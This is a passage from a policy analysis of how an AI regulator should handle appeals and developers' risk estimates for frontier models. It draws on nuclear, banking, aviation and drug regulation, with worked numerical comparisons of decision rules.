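Those assumptions can determine the result. In 2013, a contractor at the Nine Mile Point plant opened the wrong electrical cabinet during a refuelling shutdown, and the reactor later lost cooling for about half an hour. The NRC's *Nine Mile Point Nuclear Station, Units 1 and 2* (2013) puts the chance that operators would fail to restore cooling in time at 4.2 in 10,000, and that they would fail to add water at 4 in 100,000. Multiplying the two gives 1.7 in 100 million. But NRC guidance doesn't let analysts put a combination of human errors below 1 in a million, because one mistake can make another more likely. Using that minimum, about sixty times the product, brought the finding to the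 border between Green and White.

The NRC told the owner that this minimum was the most influential input and invited comments on it before making a final decision. That was the right time to dispute it. Under the current rules, the owner couldn't appeal the minimum after that decision if the staff had explained why they kept it.

An accepted appeal goes to a panel of at least two technical experts and an enforcement specialist. Only one of them must be new to the case, so the panel isn't very independent. The panel can raise the finding as well as lower it, which should discourage weak appeals.

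Under the NRC's rules, the developer in the running example couldn't appeal the regulator's assumption about defeated filters if the regulator had justified it. This would be fair only if the developer had seen the assumption and had a chance to respond before the decision. The reviewer should also check that the regulator addressed the developer's test results, since otherwise almost any explanation would count as a justification.

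### Why appeals favour release

Developers appeal against refusals, but they have no reason to appeal when the regulator clears a model. The people a wrongly cleared model would harm don't know that it would harm them, and they usually can't see the evidence.

If the law lets a panel make its own estimate on appeal, false clearances become more common, even when the panel is as accurate and honest as the regulator. The developer appeals only when the regulator's figure is above the threshold, and the model then passes if the panel's figure is below it. The model therefore passes if either figure is below the threshold. This has the same effect as using the lower figure, which is the opposite of the higher-figure rule.

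A regulator that knows its risk estimates are too high should correct them openly. If regulators are too cautious, as a developer might argue, a second chance would correct some of their mistakes, but it would also help developers with dangerous models, and nobody would have decided how much it should help.

A panel that defers to the regulator asks only whether the regulator's reasoning was sound, so a developer can't win just because the panel's own estimate happened to come out lower. The drawback is that a well-explained mistake survives. A successful appeal should send the case back to the regulator instead of clearing the model, since a flaw in the reasoning doesn't show that the risk is low. US courts sometimes return a decision to an agency for more work while leaving it in force. In *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, Marotta expects more projects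 to go ahead for this reason even when a court finds an error. The same practice could keep a regulator's refusal in force while it reconsiders.

Deferring to the regulator doesn't get its clearances reviewed. One remedy is to let third parties appeal. The Natural Resources Defense Council did so over nuclear waste. But US federal courts require a challenger to show a concrete injury, which would be difficult for someone complaining of a small chance of an attack somewhere in the world. They also usually refuse to review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action, following a presumption the Supreme Court set out in 1985. EU courts require most challengers to show that a decision affects them directly and individually.

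There may also be no decision to challenge, because developers in the EU don't need approval to release a model and the AI Office can let one stay on the market by taking no action. If a business that builds on a model has complained about it, the Commission must hear that business before closing the proceedings that follow. Uuk wanted researchers and civil society groups to be able to submit evidence too, and the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluations, but the final regulation provides for neither.

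A panel within the regulatory system could hear challenges from parties that a court would turn away. It could show the evidence to named outside experts under a duty of confidentiality, as the EU already does for experts working for a provider. A competitor might use an appeal to delay a rival's model, so the panel would need a way to reject weak cases quickly.

Automatic review doesn't depend on anyone complaining. In 1957, the US Congress required an independent committee of experts to review applications for reactor licences and publish its advice. An AI regulator could send a panel every clearance for which its own risk estimate was within a factor of ten of the threshold, along with the refusals that developers contest. The panel should make its estimate before it learns what the regulator decided. If people will be able to download the model, the panel would have to finish its review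 before the release.

If the panel could overturn the regulator in all these cases, its estimate would replace the regulator's whenever the decision was close. That may justify the extra effort if the panel is more accurate, but otherwise it would only replace one set of errors with another. The panel could instead check a random sample of clearances, which would take less work. This would stop fewer dangerous models, but it would show whether the regulator was clearing too many.

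### Appeals that outlast the model

Anthropic released four Claude Opus models from May 2025 (Opus 4) to February 2026 (Opus 4.6), or about one every three months. The next table compares that interval with the procedures described above.

| Procedure | Length | Number of three-month release gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to reply to the European Commission's preliminary findings | 21 days | 0.2 |
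| NRC appeal, if everyone uses the full time allowed | 105 days | 1.2 |
| EPA's reconsideration of ethylene oxide, once it agreed to reconsider | 10.5 months | 3.5 |
| Ethylene oxide, from the petition after reconsideration to the ruling | 18 months | 6 |
| Ethylene oxide, from the rule to the ruling | 4 years | 16 |
| Nuclear waste, from the first rule to the Supreme Court's last ruling | 9 years | 36 |

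The Environmental Law Reporter (1983) says the nuclear waste dispute lasted more than ten years, including both rulemaking and litigation. The dispute went to the Supreme Court twice. The NRC's 105 days are much closer to what AI would need, but they follow a decision that can take 255 days.

If a regulator blocks a model, its developer will often do better to submit its next model with stronger evidence than to spend years defending the old one. If the developer appeals to a court, whatever the regulator allows during the appeal is likely to be the final outcome for that model.

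An appeal can still be useful if the disputed assumption will come up again. EPA used its ethylene oxide value in more than one rule, and an AI regulator would probably use the same method to estimate the chance that successive models' filters will be defeated. Developers and outside critics should therefore be able to challenge a method at any time, without waiting for a refusal. The current model's status wouldn't change during the challenge, and the regulator would apply the result to the next model it assessed.

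## What keeps a developer's figure honest?

A developer knows more about its model than the people who review it, and it usually gains if they believe the risk is low. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the origin of the standard economic account of such advice. In its model, an adviser knows something that a decision-maker doesn't and sends a report that nobody can check. The report affects the adviser only through the decision that follows. If the two want different things, the adviser in effect divides the possible values into bands and reports only which band contains the true value. Under some further assumptions, the reports can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

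Suppose the risk is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, equally likely to be anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale. The developer wants the regulator to act on a figure lower than the true one. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance, in orders of magnitude, between the figure the regulator acts on and the figure that side wants.

| How much lower the developer wants the figure to be | Most bands it can credibly report |
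|---|---|
| A factor of 1.3 | 4 |
| A factor of 3.2 | 2 |
| A factor of 10 or more | 1, so the report conveys nothing |

In the middle case, the two bands meet at 1 in 1,000. The regulator acts on about 1 in 32,000, the middle of the lower band, after a "low" report and on about 1 in 320 after a "high" one. A developer whose true risk is 1 in 1,000 wants the regulator to act on 1 in 3,200, which is a factor of ten from either figure, so it has no preference between the two reports. The lower band includes the threshold of 1 in 10,000, so the regulator can't tell from a "low" report whether the model should pass.

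Approval decisions are harder still, because the developer wants approval unless the risk is high enough to worry its shareholders. Suppose approval would earn the developer $100 million and a catastrophe would cost it $20 billion, its entire value. It would want to release the model at any risk below 1 in 200. If it asks for approval, the regulator learns only that the developer thinks the risk is below 1 in 200, which is fifty times the threshold.

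### Evidence the regulator can check

A developer can be more convincing if it hands over test results that the regulator can verify, but it can still choose which results to hand over. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, 2026) tested how much that choice matters. In their experiment, one player saw the true state of the world and several noisy but genuine signals about it, and could show another player only one or three of those signals. The first player wanted the second to guess high, and the second wanted to guess correctly.

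When players could show every signal they had, they often hid the bad ones. When they had 10 or 50 signals to choose from, they mostly showed the best ones instead. The guessers became more sceptical as the number of signals to choose from grew, but they were still too optimistic. Their mistakes about hidden and selected evidence were similar in size, but selection did more damage overall because it was much more common. A minority of players refused to show flattering signals when the truth was bad, so the disclosures were more informative than the theory predicted.

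Suppose a safe model passes a given test 90% of the time and a dangerous one passes 30% of the time. If the regulator picks the test, a pass is three times as likely from the safe model as from the dangerous one. If the developer can run ten independent tests like this and report only the best result, even the dangerous model will produce a pass 97% of the time, so a reported pass is almost no evidence that the model is safe.

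A rule that requires developers to disclose a fixed number of results would therefore do little if they can choose from many. Farina and colleagues also doubt that regulators could enforce a direct ban on selecting which results to disclose, because such selection is hard to detect. That may be too pessimistic for AI, since tests run on a computer usually leave logs. A regulator could make developers register each test before running it, as drug companies must for most clinical trials, and then check the register against the logs.

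A second informed adviser can also help. The economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2001 that, in a model like Crawford and Sobel's, consulting two experts with opposite biases always helps, but adding a second expert who shares the first one's bias never does. An evaluator that depends on the developer for future work may share the developer's bias. A biosecurity agency that expects blame for any attack is probably biased the other way, so its opinion would be more useful if it has seen the same evidence.

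### What banks did with their own risk models

The best evidence that regulated firms shade their risk estimates comes from banking. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate let the bank hold less capital.

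German supervisors approved these models one loan portfolio at a time. Two banks lending to the same firm in the same year could therefore both estimate its probability of default, even though only one bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that the estimates were 22–29% lower when they affected capital requirements. Losses on those loans were no lower, and the banks charged similar or higher interest on them, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk.

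The shortfall was larger when Behn and colleagues compared the estimates with actual defaults. Using the actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by 76%. For the loans that banks rated safest, the requirement would have more than tripled. A small cut in the estimate saves the most capital on these same loans.

Some of these low estimates could have occurred without any bank shading its figures. If the bank with the most optimistic model offers a firm the best terms, it will win the loan, and the risk estimate on record will be too low. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but they point to the interest rates, and to larger shortfalls at banks with less capital, as evidence of shading.

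In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's risk. *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared these estimates at fifteen banks. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan. The gap was as large as one percentage point, enough to change the risk counted against a typical loan by about a third. The pattern held when Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as how cautious they are. The estimates from banks with less capital also matched the interest rates they charged less closely.

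*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines the daily trading loss that a bank says it expects to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. If these figures were accurate, a bank's losses would exceed them 0.63 times a quarter on average. The overall average was close to that, at 0.54 breaches a quarter, but it was 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 1.52 in 2007–2009. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. Banks' figures were therefore least reliable during the financial crisis, when regulators most needed them.

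In the running example, a correction of the size found by comparing German banks would barely matter, raising the developer's figure from 1 in 100,000 to at most 1.4 in 100,000. But supervisors had approved the banks' models, and defaults are common enough to check estimates against. Behn and colleagues found a larger gap between capital requirements and losses where the rules gave banks more discretion, and an AI developer has far more discretion than any bank. AI developers could therefore shade their estimates much more than banks did, though the bank studies can't show how much more.

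### Fines for false statements

California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. New York's RAISE Act has a similar ban, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The European Commission can fine a provider that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

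A fine deters a developer from reporting a false figure only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds what the developer gains. The table assumes that the developer gets an approval worth $100 million by reporting a false figure.

| Maximum fine | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|
| California: $1 million per violation | Can't deter, even at 100% |
| New York: $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Can't deter, even at 100% |
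| EU, for a provider with $50 billion in turnover: $1.5 billion | About 7% |

The California limit comes from a California Legislature analysis and the New York figures from Morrison Foerster. Both states reduced their maximum from $10 million for a first violation, but even $10 million wouldn't have been enough. Prosecutors might count one false figure as several violations if the developer repeated it, but in California they would need a hundred violations to match the gain. The EU's limit of 3% of turnover is a much heavier penalty for a large company, but if the approval were worth $1 billion, the chance of being caught would have to be at least 67% for the expected fine to match the gain.

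It's also hard to prove that a risk figure is false, since the regulator has only its own judgement to set against the developer's. According to the California State Assembly, lawmakers exempted a company's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption is sensible, but it leaves the ban useful mainly against developers who invent test results or whose own records contradict their public statements.

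### Comparing the submitted figure with the internal one

An auditor can catch a developer that believes one figure and reports another, even without knowing the true risk, by comparing the submission with drafts, board papers, individual staff forecasts, and what the company told its insurers. METR could see that Anthropic's private account of its research speed-up was less definite than the public one because it had read both.

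For these comparisons, the regulator needs a law that makes developers keep their working papers and hand them over. California receives confidential summaries, normally every three months, about models that companies use internally, and it could check them against what each company publishes. Abaluck would go further, adding regular audits of whether the AI evaluators had received complete information and criminal liability for developers that wilfully concealed it. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe California's approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence while giving government the power to check it, and conclude that the state will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate.

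Once staff know that auditors will read everything, they may stop writing down worrying numbers. The comparison works best if the company needs an accurate figure for some other purpose. A bank will lose money if it underestimates a borrower's risk when setting the interest rate, so the rate reflects a fairly honest estimate of that risk. An AI developer may have no equivalent figure, since few of its ordinary business decisions depend on whether the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 or 5 in 10,000.

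A regulator could also ask several developers to estimate the same thing, such as the chance that a serious group will try to use AI for a biological attack this year, and look for developers whose estimates are consistently lower than the others'. Plosser and Santos warn that firms that know about the comparison may report what they expect the others to report. The estimates would then agree without being any more accurate.

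A regulator will learn of some discrepancies only if an employee reports them. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, SB 53 protects employees who go to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority because they reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk creates a "specific and substantial danger" or that the developer has broken the law. SB 53 also bans misleading statements, so an employee could report a misleading figure. But lawmakers removed contractors from the protection, and contractors may run the tests. Employees who own shares in the company would also lose money if their report blocked a release.

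### Scoring forecasts against what happens

Audits won't catch a developer that sincerely believes an optimistic figure. A regulator can instead score the developer's forecasts against what happens. It should use a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe.

Under the Brier score, a developer minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the probability it believes. Suppose it believes there is a 30% chance that testers will break its filters within a month. If it reports 30%, its expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If it reports 10%, the expected penalty rises to 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25, and reporting 50% gives the same result. Any dishonest report raises the expected penalty by the square of the difference between the report and the belief, which in both cases here is 0.2² = 0.04.

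Suppose the regulator charges the developer $10 million multiplied by its score. A developer that believes the risk is 30% but reports 10% would pay an extra $0.4 million on average. If the lower figure wins an approval worth $100 million, the developer will pay the extra charge. To deter it, the regulator would have to multiply the score by more than $2.5 billion. A developer that honestly reported 30% would then owe about $1.2 billion if the testers succeeded. If the answer will be known within a month, the regulator would do better to wait for it.

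For the catastrophe itself, the penalties needed to deter a false report would be absurdly large. If a developer believed the probability was 5 in 10,000 but reported 1 in 100,000, its expected Brier score would worsen so little that the regulator would have to multiply the score by more than $400 trillion to outweigh a $100 million approval. A score based on the logarithm of the probability is more sensitive to rare events and lowers the multiplier to about $68 billion. Even then, if the catastrophe happened, the developer would owe nearly $800 billion, and the regulator would have to collect it after a million people had died.

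Scoring is therefore more practical for frequent, less serious events, as Abaluck proposes, and best for forecasts that don't decide a release. Bank supervisors have scored forecasts of trading losses in a similar way for decades. They put a bank in the Green zone if it had at most four breaches in the past year, Yellow for five to nine, and Red for ten or more. Yellow brings closer scrutiny and usually higher capital requirements.

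Even with about 250 trading days a year, the method often misclassifies banks. A bank whose losses exceed its stated limit on exactly 1% of days, the intended rate, will leave the Green zone in about 11% of years. A bank whose losses exceed it on 2% of days will stay Green in about 44% of years. An AI regulator might have only a dozen outcomes a year to score.

Penalties also arrive too late. A bank that is short of capital today may under-report its risk and accept a higher requirement next year, when money might be easier to raise. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) reports 50% more under-reporting after a change in US rules that was meant to capture market risk better. A developer racing a competitor would probably make the same trade, because it might have replaced the model by the time it received a poor score.

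Begley and colleagues also found that banks just inside the Yellow zone had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just inside the Green zone. A bank in the Yellow zone has already incurred much of the penalty, so it has less to lose from further breaches. A regulator that scores developers should therefore increase the penalty steadily with each further error.

AI developers would control many of the outcomes as well as the forecasts. If a regulator scored a developer on how many serious incidents its model caused, the developer could improve its score by reporting fewer incidents. The EU requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of this duty legally uncertain. California narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause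 harm, which excludes near misses that a regulator could have used for scoring. Results from independent testers would be safer to use.

### Lower figures without a false statement

A developer can lower its figure by choosing favourable methods. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova examined three choices that the rules left to 17 large banks: how to simulate losses, how to estimate losses over ten days, and how much past data to use. The reported risk could be 10–50% lower depending on the choice. Banks with little capital were about 30% less likely to make the cautious choices. Outside turbulent periods, the less cautious methods didn't cause many breaches, so scoring would rarely have exposed them.

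An AI developer can choose how long testers have to attack the filters, how skilled the testers are, and which version of the model they see. If three defensible choices each lowered the risk estimate by 30%, an estimate of 2.5 in 10,000 would fall to 0.86 in 10,000, and the model would pass.

The regulator could prescribe the methods itself, but Behn and colleagues doubt that this would have solved the problem in banking, because firms adapt to whatever model determines their requirements. An AI developer could train its model on the prescribed tests until it passed, and the model could still be dangerous in ways the tests didn't cover. The regulator could make this harder by keeping some tests secret and replacing them often.

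Developers can also avoid looking for bad news. Behn and colleagues suggest that German banks may have stopped recording unfavourable impressions of borrowers, which were inputs to their approved models. A developer that never pays skilled attackers to test its filters can truthfully say that it knows of no way to defeat them, so a ban on false statements wouldn't solve the problem. A better remedy is for the regulator to assume the worst plausible value for anything the developer hasn't investigated. In the running example, it could assume a 10% chance that users will defeat the filters until a thorough test shows otherwise. A developer confident in its filters would then want the test.

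Third, the developer could redesign the product so that its risk falls just below the threshold. The regulator wants this if the redesign really reduces the risk. But the developer could also split one product into two models with a risk of 0.9 in 10,000 each. Both would pass, and together they would create almost twice the acceptable risk. The regulator can prevent this by adding up the risks of related models.

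A figure just below the threshold also gives little assurance. If estimates are typically off by a factor of about three in either direction, a model rated at 0.9 in 10,000 has about a 46% chance of being over the threshold, even if the developer hasn't shaded the figure. Requirements that tighten gradually as risk rises would give developers less reason to land just under a particular number, but they wouldn't end shading. Banks' capital requirements rise gradually with estimated risk, and German banks still underestimated risk at every level.

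### Would heavy penalties stop developers from estimating risk?

A reader who commented on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* objected that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The objection has some force, because neither California nor New York requires a numerical estimate. A developer can write "low" rather than calculate a risk of 3 in 10,000, which would create evidence that someone could use against it. Larger fines would give developers even more reason to be vague.

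A regulator can deal with developers who report nothing by requiring a figure, the reasoning behind it and a minimum set of tests before it raises the penalties. But penalizing underestimates more heavily than overestimates can lead developers to overstate the risk. Suppose the regulator later settles on a better estimate and compares the developer's figure with it. The developer loses nine times as much for each order of magnitude by which its figure was too low as for each by which it was too high. It then does best to report a figure that it thinks the risk has only a 10% chance of exceeding. If its own estimates have a median of 0.4 in 10,000, a mean of 0.8 in 10,000 and a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, that figure is about 1.8 in 10,000. The regulator would then refuse a model that the developer believed was below the threshold.

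Penalties for concealment, invented results and skipped tests don't have this effect, because a developer can avoid them without inflating its figure. Regulators can also reduce the penalty when a developer corrects its own figure. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a smaller but certain penalty for those who report themselves can work well alongside a larger one for those who are caught. If a correction would cost the developer $100 million in lost sales, and the regulator would otherwise have a 20% chance of discovering the problem, the penalty for hiding it must exceed $500 million to make the correction worthwhile financially. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the developer would do better financially to stay quiet, even if the regulator waived the penalty for reporting the problem.

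## What happens when the regulator is wrong?

A regulator can underestimate a risk and approve a dangerous product, or overestimate it and block a safe one. It can also estimate the risk reasonably well and then make a bad decision. Few AI regulators have a record to study, so the evidence on how and why regulators err comes from aviation and medicines.

### A forecast of fifteen crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software that Boeing hadn't told pilots about had reacted to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. Eight days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond.

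On 3 December, FAA staff projected that if Boeing never fixed the software, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over its 30-year life, even with the directive in force. The estimate appears in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after many other countries had done so.

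On the FAA's own numbers, the decision was less reckless than "fifteen crashes" suggests. The projection covered a planned fleet of 4,800 aircraft. If they all flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 were flying in early 2019, so the chance of a crash between the analysis and 10 March was about 1%, or 2% if the fleet averaged half its planned size over those 30 years. The chance of one before the July fix was a few per cent. Aerospace America reports that the FAA's head defended the decision by saying the agency had believed the directive was enough.

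The FAA's estimate was probably too low. Its staff had assumed that 1 in 100 pilots would fail to react properly if the software misfired. If the true rate was 1 in 10 and the rest of the calculation was right, the risk was ten times higher. The second crash was about nine times as likely under the 1 in 10 rate as under the FAA's.

In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to recognise and react to this kind of failure within four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing told the committee that it couldn't find any record of having shared this finding with the FAA.

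The regulator's figure therefore wasn't independent of the company's. Boeing had designed the aircraft assuming that pilots would act as the backup, and the FAA made the same assumption in its risk estimate. The FAA's later simulator tests of pilot reaction times, run before the aircraft returned to service, may not have been fully independent either. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" them.

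### Too few people and too little data

The FAA also had few people who could have questioned the estimate. By 2022, it had only one recognised expert in its method for assessing risks to aircraft in service, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). The method relied on data from manufacturers and airlines, but no explicit agreement required them to supply it on time. The FAA gave its analysts no guidance on handling uncertainty, and the method had no proper way to estimate how reliably crews would perform. The National Academies recommended that the FAA study whether outsiders should review its most important estimates.

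The Transportation Department's inspector general similarly found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash, HSToday reports. A later review found that the FAA had broadly followed its own process after the crashes, but hadn't updated the guidance in over a decade and had no numerical data on how pilots react to unusual situations, according to HSToday. That suggests the FAA needed a better process as well as people willing to follow it.

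The House committee's staff put more weight on "regulatory capture", in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. They noted that the FAA's safety chief had left the agency to work for a trade association that represents Boeing, then returned. He was away from the agency for most of the aircraft's certification and played no part in approving it, so his career is weak evidence about that decision. But it illustrates a problem AI regulators will share, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or may want to.

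Disagreement inside the FAA didn't correct the error in time. After the second crash, an FAA engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the agency's standard, Airliner Watch (2023) reports. The engineer never finished it, and managers never reviewed it, because the FAA lacked detailed flight data. The inspector general found that officials had not overruled a staff recommendation but had delayed the grounding, leaving the aircraft flying while they sought better data, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*.

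Some of these problems persist. Twice in 2023, a device that protects the 737 MAX's engines after a bird strike filled a plane with smoke. One FAA team wanted to change take-off procedures until Boeing and the engine's maker had a permanent fix. Another team, which had the final say, thought the change would add to pilots' workload and create new dangers. The FAA's accident investigators warned that the agency's risk method "may not be conservative enough", according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. The inspector general found that the deciding team hadn't addressed all the investigators' concerns. Another audit found that FAA inspectors had too little training in using United Airlines' safety data to fully assess its maintenance problems (Fortune, 2026).

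### Is drug approval too strict?

Critics of the FDA usually accuse it of being too cautious. The agency gets blamed when it approves a drug that kills people, because the victims can be identified, but most of the people whom a rejected drug would have saved never find out. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA gives too much weight to deaths it might cause by approving a drug, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse.

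Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe the bias with a weight, w, on deaths that a drug causes compared with deaths it prevents. Someone with a w of 1.5 would only just accept a drug that had a 15% chance of saving their life and a 10% chance of killing them. Viscusi and Zeckhauser prefer a w of 1, which treats all deaths alike. If an AI regulator used a w of 1.5 for deaths caused by a model it had cleared, its threshold would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 15,000.

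Some of the FDA's delays came from slowness rather than caution. A 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees to fund its reviews, and set time goals for those reviews. The median time to approve a standard drug fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003. The share of new US drugs approved in the US before any other country rose from 28% before the law to 50% after further reforms in 1997. A regulator with more staff can therefore shorten delays without lowering its standards.

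Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, tried to measure whether those standards are right. A conventional trial gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. Tightening that limit makes an effective drug more likely to fail, unless the company tests more patients. Isakov and colleagues used data on how much harm each disease causes to weigh the two errors against each other, then looked for the limit with the lowest expected harm.

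For pancreatic cancer, the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times looser than the conventional one. Most patients will soon die without a new treatment, so they lose little by trying one that doesn't work. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard was too loose. An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), put the best limit at 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

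These results depend on how the researchers valued side effects and lost years of life, and they concern whether a drug works more than how dangerous it is. But they are good evidence that one fixed standard can be too strict for some products and too lax for others. A rule that an AI developer must always prove its case to 95% has the same problem. It is too strict for the running example, where the best standard is 82%, but it would be too lax if the regulator's figure were 50 in 10,000, which would make the best standard 98%.

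The FDA's caution and the FAA's delay may both come from a reluctance to disturb whatever is already happening. The FDA's critics mostly study drugs that patients can't yet buy, whereas the 737 MAX was already in service. The FDA is more relaxed about drugs already on the market. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that it mostly tolerates doctors prescribing approved drugs for untested uses, although in a 2001 survey 73% of such uses had little or no scientific support. If regulators do have this bias, an AI regulator that approves models before release will tend to be too strict, and one that can only intervene afterwards, like the EU's AI Office, will tend to be too lenient.

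Critics of the FDA also argue that wrongful approvals tend to be discovered because patients get hurt, while wrongful refusals do not correct themselves. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* gives this as a reason to guard especially against wrongful refusals. The argument is weaker for an AI catastrophe, because even a model whose risk is well above the threshold would probably go many years without causing one, and the regulator that cleared it would appear to have been right.

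### Comparing the rules on one example

Suppose two AI models come up for approval. One has a true yearly risk of about 3.2 in 10,000, half an order of magnitude above the threshold. The other has a true yearly risk of about 0.32 in 10,000, half an order of magnitude below it. The regulator and the developer each estimate the risk honestly, with independent, bell-shaped errors that have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude.

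If the regulator uses only its own estimate, it clears the dangerous model when that estimate is more than one standard deviation too low, which happens 16% of the time. It refuses the safe model equally often. The other rules change these rates as follows.

Under the higher-figure rule, the dangerous model passes only if both figures are too low, which has a probability of 0.159², or 2.5%. But the safe model is blocked if either figure is too high, which has a probability of 1 − 0.841², or 29%. If an appeal panel makes a fresh estimate whenever the regulator refuses a model, one low figure is enough to pass, so the dangerous model passes 29% of the time and the safe model is blocked 2.5% of the time.

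Averaging two figures on the logarithmic scale divides the typical error by √2, to 0.35 orders of magnitude. The threshold is then 1.41 standard deviations from either model's true risk, and each error rate falls to 8%. If the regulator also requires 95% confidence that the risk is below the threshold, the average must be below 0.26 in 10,000.

The last column of the table gives the average cost of errors per model if half of submitted models are dangerous and half are safe. It uses the same benefit and catastrophe loss as before, so a false clearance costs $2.16 billion and a false refusal costs $0.68 billion.

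| Rule | False clearance | False refusal | Average cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's figure alone | 16% | 16% | $226 million |
| Higher figure | 2.5% | 29% | $127 million |
| Logarithmic average | 8% | 8% | $112 million |
| Logarithmic average, threshold of 0.64 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 19% | $93 million |
| Logarithmic average, 95% confidence | 0.1% | 59% | $203 million |
| Median with a third estimate | 7% | 7% | $96 million |
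| Fresh estimate on appeal against refusals only | 29% | 2.5% | $324 million |

In the fourth row, the regulator averages the two figures and lowers the threshold to 0.64 in 10,000. It clears the dangerous model as rarely as it would under the higher-figure rule, but wrongly refuses the safe one 19% of the time instead of 29%. The higher-figure rule does worse because it ignores how low the other figure is, which is useful information if both parties are honest. The lower threshold is close to the 0.67 in 10,000 that follows from a w of 1.5, so a regulator that wanted this much caution could say openly how much extra weight it was giving to deaths from models it had cleared.

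Averaging all three estimates would reduce both error rates to 4%, compared with 7% for the median. But the median works better when a developer heavily understates the risk. If the developer understated it by a factor of 100, the regulator would clear the dangerous model 72% of the time using the three-way average and 29% using the median.

### When the two parties disagree

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same trade-off in organisations. Their 1985 paper, *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared a hierarchy, where two reviewers must both approve a project, with a "polyarchy", where approval by either is enough. If each reviewer approves a bad project with probability p, a hierarchy approves it with probability p² and a polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). The higher-figure rule works like a hierarchy, and a fresh estimate on appeal works like a polyarchy.

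The two arrangements give different results only when the reviewers disagree, so Sah and Stiglitz ask whether a project that splits the reviewers is worth approving on average. The answer depends on how common bad projects are and how much they cost.

In this example, the two figures fall on opposite sides of the threshold 27% of the time, whether the model is dangerous or safe. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't help the regulator tell which kind of model it has. The regulator should refuse if the chance that a submitted model is dangerous, multiplied by $2.16 billion, is more than the chance that it's safe, multiplied by $0.68 billion, which is true when more than 24% of submitted models are dangerous.

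So the higher-figure rule works best when developers often submit dangerous models. If only one in ten were dangerous, the rule's average cost would rise from $127 million to $185 million per model, compared with $65 million for the plain logarithmic average. Nobody knows what proportion of frontier AI models are dangerous, and it would probably change as capabilities improved.

Sah and Stiglitz assume that reviewers tell each other only whether they approve. A regulator can usually see the estimates themselves, and should care whether the developer's estimate is just below the threshold or a hundred times lower. Averaging the estimates uses that information, so it does better when both parties are honest, but it also gives the developer a way to influence the result.

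### When one side's figure is biased

The next table shows the same calculation with one figure biased. In the first case, the developer shades its figure, making it half an order of magnitude too low on average. In the second, the developer is honest and the regulator's figure is half an order of magnitude too high, perhaps because the regulator fears blame. The third estimator and the appeal panel are unbiased in both cases.

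| Rule | Developer shades: false clearance | Developer shades: false refusal | Regulator overstates: false clearance | Regulator overstates: false refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's figure alone | 16% | 16% | 2% | 50% |
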